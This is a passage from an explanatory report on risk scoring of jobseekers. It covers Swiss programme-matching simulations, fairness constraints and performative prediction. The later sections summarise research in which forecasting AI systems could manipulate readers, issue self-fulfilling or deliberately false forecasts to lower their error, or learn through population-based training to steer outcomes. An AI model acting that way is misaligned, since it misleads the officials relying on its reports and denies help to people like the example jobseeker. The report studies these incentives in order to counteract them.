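| Computer courses | 446 | −11.4 points |
| Vocational training | 423 | −11.1 points |
| Language courses | 723 | −5.3 points |
| Personality training | 582 | −1.8 points |
| Employment programmes | 321 | +1.8 points |
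| Job-search programmes | 5,868 | +3.4 points |

By these estimates, seven in ten participants were therefore on a type of programme that raised long-term unemployment. This fits the earlier evidence of lock-in from Swiss job-search programmes. The estimates are averages, and effects differ widely between people, so a programme that harms most participants could still help some.

Next, Zezulka and Genin simulated two ways of ordering the queue. One put the people at highest risk first, as in Flanders. The other, based on the Austrian plan, put people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk first, followed by everybody else in random order. Each person in turn got either the programme with room left that had the best estimated effect for them, or a randomly chosen programme. In the table below, the gender gap is the rate for women minus the rate for men.

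| Who comes first | Choice of programme | Rate and gender gap, 2003 programme sizes | Rate and gender gap, programmes five times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | Best match | 38.6%, gap 3.2 points | 34.6%, gap 0.9 points |
| Highest risk | Random | 40.0%, gap 3.6 points | 38.3%, gap 2.2 points |
| Middle risk | Best match | 38.6%, gap 3.4 points | 34.6%, gap 1.2 points |
| Middle risk | Random | 40.2%, gap 3.7 points | 38.3%, gap 2.4 points |

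The order of the queue hardly affected the overall rate. Matching people to programmes lowered it by about 1.5 percentage points compared with random assignment, or about 480 people in the test set. With programmes five times larger, matching lowered the rate by about 3.7 points, or nearly 1,200 people, mainly because the small programmes that worked best had more room.

Matching also narrowed the gap in long-term unemployment between people without Swiss citizenship and citizens. In 2003 the rate was 15.8 percentage points higher for people without citizenship. The gap fell to 9.5 points when the highest-risk people went first and got the best available match, and to 4.6 points with the larger programmes.

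Zezulka and Genin conclude that withholding training from the people at highest risk does not improve efficiency, which agrees with the Austrian evaluation by Eppel and colleagues. But Zezulka and Genin simulated a mild version of the Austrian plan. They moved high-risk people to the back of the queue but left every programme open to them. When programmes were five times larger, there were about 41,800 places for 32,148 people, so being at the back mainly meant missing the best courses.

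### When a fair score widens the gap

Many proposals for fair algorithms restrict the scores themselves. Zezulka and Genin tested two such constraints. "Statistical parity" requires a model to flag the same share of women and men as high-risk. "Equal opportunity" requires this only among people who become long-term unemployed. The unconstrained model flagged women 11.6 percentage points more often than men.

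When the highest-risk people came first and got the best available match, the gender gap was 3.2 points without a constraint, 3.9 with statistical parity and 4.1 with equal opportunity. The gap in 2003 was 3.9 points. With programmes five times larger, the gap was 0.9 points without a constraint, 2.6 with statistical parity and 3.0 with equal opportunity.

The constraints had this effect because women really were at higher risk. Making their scores more like men's moved some women down the queue, so they lost places on the effective programmes. If the agency had instead withheld help from people with high scores, the constraints would have got more women into programmes by lowering their scores.

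In Zezulka and Genin's results, the constraints had almost no effect on overall long-term unemployment, although the abstract also says that they undermine efforts to lower it. The overall rate was 38.6% with or without a constraint. With the larger programmes, it was 34.5% with either constraint and 34.6% without one. The constraints did change who benefited. Equal opportunity raised the rate for women from 40.4% to 40.9% and lowered the rate for men from 37.2% to 36.8%.

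Past help can also distort measures of fairness. Coston and colleagues give the example of a model that perfectly predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. The tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes. An auditor who compares the forecasts with the results will find false alarms among the boys and none among the girls, and may conclude that the model is biased. The same could happen if an employment service had offered an effective course mostly to men. Coston and colleagues therefore recommend defining fairness by what would happen without help. They also proved that a score that treats groups equally when judged by observed outcomes will usually treat them unequally when judged by outcomes without help, unless past help was given in much the same way in each group and had much the same effect.

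### How far to trust the estimates

The Swiss estimates depend heavily on there being no hidden confounding. The records are unusually detailed and include information about the caseworker and the caseworker's rating of each client's employability. But caseworkers may still have chosen people for courses because of something they did not record. Suppose motivated jobseekers have a risk 20 points lower than others, and make up 70% of people on computer courses but 40% of otherwise similar people without a course. People on the courses would then have an average risk 6 points lower even if the courses had no effect, which is more than half of the estimated effect.

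Behncke and colleagues cite earlier Swiss studies in which caseworkers were no better than chance at choosing effective programmes for their clients. This makes it less likely that caseworkers sent people to the programmes that would help them most, but they may still have sent people with better prospects to the more attractive courses.

Matching is more exposed to errors in the estimates than the other parts of the simulation, because it picks the programme that looks best for each person. If six programmes had exactly the same effect on someone, but each estimate had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the one with the best estimate would look, on average, 3.8 points better than it was. Zezulka and Genin appear to use the same estimates to choose the programmes and to calculate the results, so some of the 1.5-point gain may come from these errors.

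They acknowledge that they did not account for this uncertainty. Their standard errors for the average effects are all below 0.1 points, which is far too small to reflect it. Even a simple unemployment rate among the 858 people in the full sample who took vocational training would have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

The drop from the actual 41.4% to 40.0% under random assignment is also hard to interpret, because the 41.4% comes directly from the records and the 40.0% from estimated effects. Comparisons between two simulated policies are more reliable, since errors in the estimates partly cancel out.

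The assumption that a programme's effects stay the same becomes less plausible as the programme grows. Vocational training in the test set would go from 423 places to 2,115, and the agency would need more teachers and more employers who want the skills. Zezulka and Genin note that the assumption fails if a programme helps some people at the expense of others. Belot and colleagues estimated that other jobseekers in the Dutch trial lost one job for every three gained. At that rate, a fall of 6.8 percentage points in the Swiss simulation, from 41.4% to 34.6%, would shrink to about 4.5 points. The effects could also have changed since 2003, when a basic computer course may have been worth more to an employer than it is now.

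### Advice that caseworkers ignored

Matching also requires somebody to act on the estimates. In 2005 the Swiss government tested software that predicted how many months of stable employment each jobseeker would have over the next year under each type of programme. The software updated its predictions every two weeks and showed which programmes were significantly better than the rest. Behncke and colleagues randomly gave 146 of the 283 caseworkers in the pilot offices access to it. This appears to be the pilot that Rambjer cites.

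Caseworkers with access opened the predictions for only 37% of their clients. The first programme chosen within three months matched the software's top recommendation in 12% of cases, whether or not the caseworker had access. If any programme the software rated among the best counts as a match, the figure was 29% in both groups. The trial therefore cannot show whether the advice was good, because caseworkers almost never followed it.

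Caseworkers in Fribourg did respond to their forecast, perhaps partly because it appeared on screen during the interview, whereas those in the 2005 trial had to look the predictions up. Caseworkers in 2005 may also have had other goals. About 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main aim for clients with few qualifications was to improve the client's personal situation, 35% named lasting work and only 25% named a quick return to work, even though the law gives that priority.

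Behncke and colleagues conclude that caseworkers need incentives to follow such a system, at least during a trial. They warn that rigid rules would damage caseworkers' motivation and waste their knowledge of their clients. In the European Union, such rules could also turn the software's advice into an automated decision.

### Gaps between groups over time

The Swiss simulation covers a single round of decisions. *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2023) simulates many rounds in a simplified labour market, using invented people instead of real records.

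Each person has two skills and belongs to one of two groups, one of which is weaker on average in the second skill. Employers see both skills and are more likely to hire people whose average across the two is higher. In some runs they also favour the stronger group. The employment service sees only the first skill and the group. It predicts who will take long to find work from a history of everyone hired so far, which it keeps updating.

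People with good forecasts get a small amount of help at once. People with poor forecasts leave the market for five time steps and get six times as many rounds of help. Each round closes a fixed fraction of the distance between a person's skill and the maximum:

new skill = old skill + k × (maximum − old skill)

Scher and colleagues ran four versions. In one, the agency helped everyone; in another, only people with poor forecasts; and in a third, only people with good forecasts. In the fourth, it helped everyone, but the help was half as effective for people it had wrongly given a poor forecast.

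When the agency's model used group membership, the skill gap between the groups shrank in all four versions, though it never closed completely. It shrank least when only people with good forecasts got help. When the model ignored group membership, the gap generally stayed the same, except in a biased market where only people with good forecasts got help. The gap narrowed there because skilled members of the favoured group found work and left the pool of jobseekers, which lowered the average skill of the members who remained, and not because the weaker group's skills had caught up.

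Using group membership also treated some individuals unfairly. In the unbiased market, 10–20% of the people with poor forecasts had good prospects and would have received a good forecast if they had belonged to the other group. In the biased market, the share was about double. These people spent five time steps out of the market because of their group.

The gap narrows largely because Scher and colleagues assume that help always raises skills. Under that assumption, a group that gets more poor forecasts, and therefore more rounds of help, will tend to catch up. But the Swiss estimates suggest that a common kind of programme can keep people out of work for longer. Scher and colleagues also assume that there are enough jobs for everyone with the right skills, and they chose their settings to give reasonable results instead of fitting them to a real labour market. They describe the work as a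 proof of concept, and conclude that judging the long-term fairness of such a system requires careful modelling of the labour market around it.

### When is a better prediction worth buying?

An agency with money to spend could improve its model or help more people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, who found that adding places usually reaches more high-risk jobseekers than an equal-sized improvement in the model, express the choice as a ratio. The numerator is the extra share of high-risk people whom the agency reaches by expanding capacity by one point, meaning 1% of all jobseekers. The denominator is the extra share it reaches by raising the variance that the model explains by one point. The agency should expand capacity if

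cost of one point of capacity / cost of one point of explained variance < ratio

Suppose 10,000 people register each year, so one more point of capacity means helping 100 more people, and one more point of explained variance costs €50,000 a year. If the ratio is 2, the agency should expand capacity as long as helping those 100 people costs less than €100,000. Interviews at €100 each would cost €10,000, so the agency should hold more of them. Courses at €3,000 each would cost €300,000, so it should improve the model first. Expanding capacity can therefore lose its advantage over improving prediction when the help is expensive.

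Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also worked out when small improvements in prediction matter most, assuming that outcomes and errors follow a normal distribution. They matter most when a model explains almost nothing, because even a rough forecast is much better than choosing people at random. They also matter most when a model is nearly perfect and the agency has exactly as many places as people at risk, because correcting the last few errors would let it reach everyone at risk. In between, if a model explains 15–85% of the variance and there are no more places than people at risk, a small increase in capacity does at least as well as an equal increase in explained variance. Their German model explains 15%, at the lower edge of that range.

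A simple model may be good enough. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compared their best model with a decision tree four questions deep, which fits on a sheet of paper and is easy to explain to caseworkers. Using the tree reduced the share of high-risk people reached by 1–8%, depending on capacity. An agency could make up the difference by seeing somewhat more people.

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* extends the comparison to the data an agency collects. Its German case study sorts the available data into five groups, from basic personal details to linked employment records. Most of the improvement in reaching people at risk came from one group, their past contact with the employment agency, and the others added little. The study had no data on actual costs, so it assumed that each group of data costs as much as five points of capacity. On that assumption, an agency should spend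 first on the most informative data and then on capacity.

An agency should be careful if its model relies mostly on jobseekers' past contact with the agency, because its own decisions help create that history. Such a model may be cheap and accurate but especially prone to a feedback loop in which refusing someone help worsens their next score.

The best use of money also depends on what the agency counts as success. The same paper simulates cash transfers in Ethiopia, using a survey of 4,694 households. Collecting data costs $13 per household, and each transfer is worth $100, adjusted for local prices. If success means reaching as many households below the poverty line as possible, data collection and the number of transfers should grow together. If success also depends on how poor each household is, much of the early budget should go on data. Under the paper's formula, a small transfer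 is worth about eight times as much to a household that consumes half as much as another, so it becomes important to distinguish the very poor from the slightly poor.

Neither German analysis measures whether help shortened anyone's unemployment. An agency that wants to reduce unemployment would need to judge better predictions by the jobs they lead to. In the Swiss simulation, changing the order of the queue changed the overall rate by 0.2 points at most, while matching people to programmes changed it by about 1.5. Even if half of the gain from matching is not real, such an agency would do better to spend its research budget on finding out which programmes work for whom than on a more accurate risk score. Allocating some of the places on each programme by lottery would provide that evidence without assuming that there is no hidden confounding.

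## What should a deployed AI system do when its forecast moves the outcome?

Matching people to programmes requires an estimate of how each programme would affect them, but many systems report only one number per person, and acting on that number may make it wrong. In the invented example, Dana is one of the higher-risk jobseekers, with a 60% risk of long-term unemployment without training and 45% with it. Suppose the agency trains everyone who scores 50% or more. As in the earlier example of retraining with a cut-off, if Dana scores 60% she gets training and her risk falls to 45%, while if she scores 45% she gets no training and her risk is 60%. Either score is wrong by 15 points.

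The table shows what a system would report to the agency about Dana under four remedies that researchers have proposed. A fifth changes how developers reward the system for its report, rather than the report itself.

| Proposal | What the system reports |
|---|---|
| Forecast the result of each action | 60% without training, 45% with it |
| Find a number that stays true once the agency acts on it | No single number works under this rule |
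| Forecast as if nobody will read the answer | 60% if people with unread forecasts get no training, 52.5% if half of them do |
| Choose the action that best serves a stated goal | Train her, if the goal is to prevent long-term unemployment |

### A forecast for each action

The simplest repair is to report both of Dana's numbers. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call this a conditional forecast. If the forecast affects Dana only by deciding whether she gets training, both numbers stay correct whatever the agency does, because each already assumes one decision. In symbols, the forecast makes no further difference once the action is fixed:

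P(outcome | action, forecast) = P(outcome | action)

In their Covid-19 example, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast is high. If distancing works, a high forecast turns out too high and a low one too low. Separate forecasts of what would happen with and without distancing can both be right.

Boeken and colleagues also proved a converse. If the forecast can affect the outcome by a route other than the stated action, and the modeller knows only which variables can influence which, a correct forecast is not guaranteed to exist. Jobseeker scores have such routes. In Fribourg, caseworkers who saw a good forecast met the client sooner without changing who went on a programme, and in Denmark the message itself changed how people left benefit. The system can add these routes to its conditions, but each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of forecasts. If the conditions are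 whether Dana gets training, whether her caseworker sees the score and whether she hears it herself, the system needs eight forecasts, and the agency needs evidence about people in all eight situations.

Some reactions to a forecast are hard to include in a list of actions. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a bank whose high interest rates push borrowers into default. A separate forecast for each interest rate could account for that effect, but customers may also change their payment habits to get a better score.

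Hidden confounding can distort both numbers, as it can any estimate of a programme's effect. Only one of the two can be checked against what happens to Dana.

### A single number that comes true

An agency may still want one score per person, if only to keep its forms simple. By the argument of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, some score will come true if the outcome varies continuously with it. Suppose the agency gives Dana training with a probability equal to her score s. Her risk is then 0.6 − 0.15s, and the score that comes true solves

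s = 0.6 − 0.15s, which gives s = 0.6 / 1.15 = 52.2%

Another agency regards high scorers as a poor investment and trains Dana with probability 1 − s. Her risk there is 0.45 + 0.15s, which equals her score when s is 0.45 / 0.85, or 52.9%. The two agencies have opposite policies but would publish almost the same accurate score, and a caseworker could not learn from either score what training does for Dana.

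Calculating such a number requires information about how the outcome would respond to every score the system might publish. Retraining can find the number without that information, but only if the scores eventually stop changing from one retraining to the next.

When an agency uses a cut-off, there can be no score that is accurate once the agency acts on it, as in Dana's case, or there can be several. Suppose the agency instead refuses training to anyone who scores 50% or more. If the system gives Dana 60%, she gets no training and her risk is 60%. If it gives her 45%, she gets training and her risk is 45%. Both scores are accurate, but her risk is 15 percentage points higher with the first.

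Calibration cannot distinguish between these scores, since each matches the outcome it produces. Squared error can, but it is lower for the wrong one. When a forecast p equals the true probability, its expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60% and 0.2475 at 45%. The 60% score therefore has the smaller error, even though it denies Dana training. This is a milder case of the problem in the earlier example, where the least error coincided with the most unemployment.

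Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, construct a case with three honest forecasts. A newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system announces a probability p, the actual probability becomes

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

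The forecasts that come true are 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the forecast that probably saves the bank to the one that probably ruins it.

Sometimes the outcome jumps in response to the forecast, so that no single number comes true. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a system can still learn calibrated forecasts, however the outcome responds, if it is allowed to randomise. For example, if the agency trains people who score 50% or more, the system could give Dana 50% two thirds of the time and 49.99% otherwise. Her risk is 45% with training and 60% without it, which averages 50%. The scores therefore match the outcomes on average if 50% and 49.99% are treated as the same number.

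Perdomo points out that this agreement may be worth very little. In his example, the actual probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A system that randomises just around 50% passes every continuous test of calibration, but its expected squared error is about 0.25, the largest possible in that example. Forecasts of 0% or 100% would have an error of about 0.01. Dana's 50% forecast looks accurate, but her risk is either 45% or 60%, depending on a random draw.

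The method also needs a lot of data. If an agency wants to pass 100 calibration tests, each to within 0.05 and all with 95% confidence, Perdomo's general bound requires about 177,000 forecasts with known outcomes. The method uses each outcome to update before making the next forecast, but an employment service may wait a year for an outcome. The proof assumes that forecasts do not change people's features, so it does not cover cases where a long spell of unemployment affects a person's next score.

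### Forecasts that nobody reads

AI safety researchers have also studied this problem in "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worried that a very capable oracle might use its answers to manipulate its readers. They proposed a "counterfactual oracle". With a small probability, the developers hide an answer from everyone, wait to see what happens, and automatically reward the system for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the system gets no reward.

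The system is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, so it does best by forecasting what will happen if its answer goes unread. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains this with two linked copies of the world. People read the answer in the first copy but not in the second, and the reward depends only on the second. The system therefore gains nothing from a self-fulfilling prophecy.

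An employment service would have to decide what happens to Dana when nobody reads her score. If she gets no training, the system learns to report 60%. If caseworkers carry on as before and train half the people like her, it learns to report 52.5%, an average of her risks with and without training, weighted by how often the old policy trained people like her. To get the 60%, the service has to deny training to people whose scores it hides, which is much harder to justify than hiding the scores.

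Hiding scores is also one way to evaluate a system, so an agency could use the same comparison group for both learning and evaluation. Learning would be slow, though, because if the agency hides 1% of scores, 10,000 registrations provide only 100 usable outcomes.

The published forecasts will often be wrong, by design. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the correct hidden forecast is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast would have to be 10.5 to come true. In the experiment, the error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

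This suits an agency that wants to know how people would fare if it left them alone. If it trains Dana because of a 60% forecast, the forecast ends up 15 points too high, and nobody should count that against the system. But the forecast does not show whether training would help her, so it is not enough for an agency that wants to place people where they gain most.

Consulting a second AI system can also undermine the separation between hidden and published answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one oracle's answer and then asking another the same question. If a caseworker who cannot see Dana's score asks a different AI system about her, the original system learns to forecast what happens when people follow the other system's advice.

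### Rewarding accuracy without rewarding influence

Developers commonly reward forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which an honest probability earns the best expected score. Squared error is one such rule. The guarantee holds only if the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Suppose the system announces s and the actual risk becomes r. The expected squared error is then

(s − r)² + r(1 − r)

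The term (s − r)² measures how far the forecast misses, and r(1 − r) is the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect forecast, which shrinks as r moves away from 50%. Starting from an honest forecast, a small change in s adds almost nothing to the first term, because the miss is squared. If the change also pushes r away from 50%, the total error falls. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, when outcomes respond smoothly and in a sufficiently varied way, an honest forecast short of certainty almost never gets the best score.

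The gap between the best-scoring forecast and the actual risk depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. If a rise of one point in s changes r by a points, the gap is a times the best-scoring forecast's distance from 50%, unless that forecast is 0% or 100%. Under the gradual rule that favours high scorers, Dana's best-scoring forecast is 51.9% and her actual risk is then 52.2%. With influence this weak, the gap could not exceed 7.5 points. A 15-point effect is large compared with most of the Austrian estimates, so gradual rules would create little incentive to issue misleading jobseeker scores.

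The bank run is different because readers react strongly to the forecast. Under the formula above, announcing that a run is certain makes one 94.6% likely. The expected squared error is then 0.054, which is lower than for any of the three honest forecasts.

For outcomes with two possibilities, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as the developer likes, provided the developer knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence. But these rules reward accuracy much more at some probabilities than at others. Their proof uses a family of exponential rules. If a one-point change in the forecast can change the outcome's probability by a full point, the rule in this family that keeps forecasts within about 0.01 of the truth makes accuracy near two thirds about 131,000 times as important as accuracy near one half. If the probability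 can change by at most 0.15 points, the ratio is about six, which seems tolerable. Other rules may be less uneven, but they also prove that any rule with such a guarantee must become very uneven as the permitted error shrinks.

No scoring rule can do the same for three or more outcomes, such as finding work, staying unemployed and giving up the search. When more than one forecast would come true, the special rules still favour the highest or the lowest. Chan (2022) also found in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in a model with audits.

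Forecasting the outcome of each action gives the system another opportunity to mislead. Suppose the agency trains Dana if the forecasts show that training lowers her risk. If the system reports the truth, she gets training and its expected squared error is 0.2475. If it falsely reports that her risk with training would be 65%, she gets no training and its expected error falls to 0.24. Nobody can catch the false forecast, because Dana never gets the training.

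For the lower-risk half of the example, honest forecasts improve accuracy. This group's risk is 30% without training and 25% with it, so training them reduces the error from 0.21 to 0.1875. A system that maximised accuracy would therefore lower its error by moving training from people like Dana to people who gain a third as much from it.

Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general. One alternative they discuss is to reward the system for the result the agency wants and add a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose the system earns 1 if Dana avoids long-term unemployment, plus 0.1 × (1 − squared error). Honest forecasts then earn about 0.63 on average (0.55 + 0.075), while the lie earns about 0.48 (0.40 + 0.076).

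The bonus must stay smaller than the difference the action makes, which is 0.15 here, so the agency needs some idea of that difference before it has reliable forecasts. The agency must also take the action that looks best every time. Even then, the system has no incentive to forecast accurately for the option the agency rejects. It could claim without penalty that Dana's risk without training was 90%.

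Another alternative is to measure the miss alone and leave out the uncertainty. If the system forecasts f for n similar people who took the same action, and a share p of them become long-term unemployed, a fair estimate of the squared miss is

(p − f)² − p(1 − p) / (n − 1)

The subtracted term corrects for chance. Suppose 100 people like Dana get training and 47 become long-term unemployed. A forecast of 45% then has an estimated squared miss of −0.002, which is effectively zero, while a forecast of 65% has an estimated squared miss of 0.03. Steering people towards predictable outcomes no longer improves the result. But if nobody gets training, the false 65% still goes untested, so the agency has to use a lottery that gives every action some chance of happening, though the odds can be very uneven.

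### Can training discover the reward for steering?

A reward for steering outcomes matters only if training can lead the system to pursue it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "hidden" if a system behaves as though it did not exist, and they show that changing the training method can reveal it.

Researchers tested this with a simple task. A program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the most accurate prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary training, which adjusts a model a little at a time to reduce its current error, did not produce models that exploited this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth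 with copies of the best fifth. This often produced models that gave the wrong prediction now to make later ones easier.

Fitting a model to last year's records does not reward it for steering outcomes, because the fitting treats the recorded outcomes as fixed. But if an employment service tries several models in different offices and keeps the one with the smallest error, it may select the model that made its clients' outcomes most predictable. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the model has no understanding of it.

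Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves models between copies of the environment so that no model stays long enough to benefit from the changes it caused. This worked in simple tests, but not in their simulation of a content recommendation service. Rotating models between job centres would not help in Dana's case either. The score affects the same outcome that the agency later uses to judge it, so the model can benefit even after it has been moved.

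### Choosing an action

If accuracy can reward the wrong result, an agency could stop treating accuracy as the goal. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) distinguishes forecasting outcomes from steering people towards good ones. It proposes that a system first model the probability of the outcome under each possible decision, then choose the decision that best serves a goal people have stated.

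Dana's two risks show how much depends on the goal. The figures in the table are based on an assumed course cost of €3,000 and an assumed loss for each case of long-term unemployment. Lower figures are better in every row.

| Goal | With training | Without training | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk of long-term unemployment | 45% | 60% | Train |
| Lowest total cost, if long-term unemployment costs €30,000 | €16,500 | €18,000 | Train |
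| Lowest total cost, if long-term unemployment costs €15,000 | €9,750 | €9,000 | Do not train |
| Lowest squared error | 0.2475 | 0.24 | Do not train |

The forecasts are the same in every row, so the agency can change its goal without building a new model. Kim and Perdomo call a model an "omnipredictor" if it supports good decisions for a whole collection of goals. For each goal, the model's estimate of the average loss must be about right under every decision rule the agency wants to compare and under the rule the model itself recommends, but the model does not have to describe the world perfectly. They proved that its recommendations then do about as well as the best rule in the comparison, and that reasonably simple models can meet this standard even if the causes of the outcome are very complicated.

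Simply fitting an ordinary model is not enough to meet the standard, as Kim and Perdomo show with an example like this one. Suppose a course cuts the risk for half of jobseekers from 60% to 40% and raises it for the other half from 40% to 60%. The course has no effect on average, and if places are given out by coin toss, both halves have the same average risk. A logistic regression with one weight for the type of person and another for the course will predict a 50% risk for everyone, with or without the course. The model needs an extra term for the combination of the two. Many employment services use logistic regression, so the point applies to them directly.

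The learning method also needs records in which programme places were assigned by lottery, but it assumes nothing about how strongly decisions affect outcomes, so cut-offs don't cause problems for it. It does assume that decisions don't change people's features, and it excludes strategic behaviour, such as changing questionnaire answers to get into or avoid a programme.

The method also considers each person separately. In the example of 1,000 jobseekers, a system set to minimise long-term unemployment would recommend training for all of them, and the agency would still have to decide who gets the 500 places.

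In practice, this approach and conditional forecasts use the same two numbers but differ in who makes the choice. A caseworker who sees 60% and 45% can also consider Dana's wishes or something missing from her records. A system that reports only "train" has already applied somebody's goal, so an agency that wants caseworkers to use their own judgement should show them the forecasts as well.

### Who answers for a harmful forecast that comes true?

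Suppose the agency refuses training to high scorers, the system gives Dana a 60% chance of being out of work in a year, and a year later she is. The developer can truthfully say that the forecast was accurate, and the agency can truthfully say that it followed the forecast. But a forecast of 45% would also have been accurate, because the agency would not have refused her training.

Fybish and Susnjak describe two attitudes to such cases, which they take from Khosrowi. On the "appraisal" view, a forecast's influence can do good, so the developer might reasonably choose 45% for Dana because that score comes true and gets her the training. On the "mitigation" view, the influence is a disturbance that the developer should model and counteract. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because letting values shape forecasts can undermine people's trust in the forecasts, while trying to cancel the influence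 may lose its benefits.

The objection to the appraisal view is partly right here. If caseworkers learned that the system picked whichever true score led to the better result, they could no longer treat a low score as information about the client. Reporting Dana's risk both with and without the training avoids much of this problem. The system then doesn't choose between good and bad outcomes, and whoever refuses the training must do so knowing it would have cut her risk by 15 points.

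Responsibility can then follow the choices people made. The agency is responsible for the rule that turns a high risk into a refusal, since Dana would have received help with the same 60% under the opposite rule. The developer is responsible for supplying a single number without stating what action it assumes, and for any reward that favours the harmful forecast over the harmless one. A caseworker is responsible for refusing help only if the rules and the time available realistically allow a different decision. Under the SCHUFA judgment, calculating a score counts as a decision when others rely heavily on it, which is a legal reason not to place all the responsibility on the caseworker.

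The European Union's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, addresses part of the problem. Systems count as high-risk under the Act if public authorities use them to judge whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those benefits and services. A score that controls access to training may well qualify. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after deployment, Article 15 requires developers to limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to take measures against such feedback loops. That covers a model that keeps learning from outcomes its own scores have shaped. But Dana's forecast can come true even if the model never changes, because the agency can refuse her the course after the model gives her 60%.
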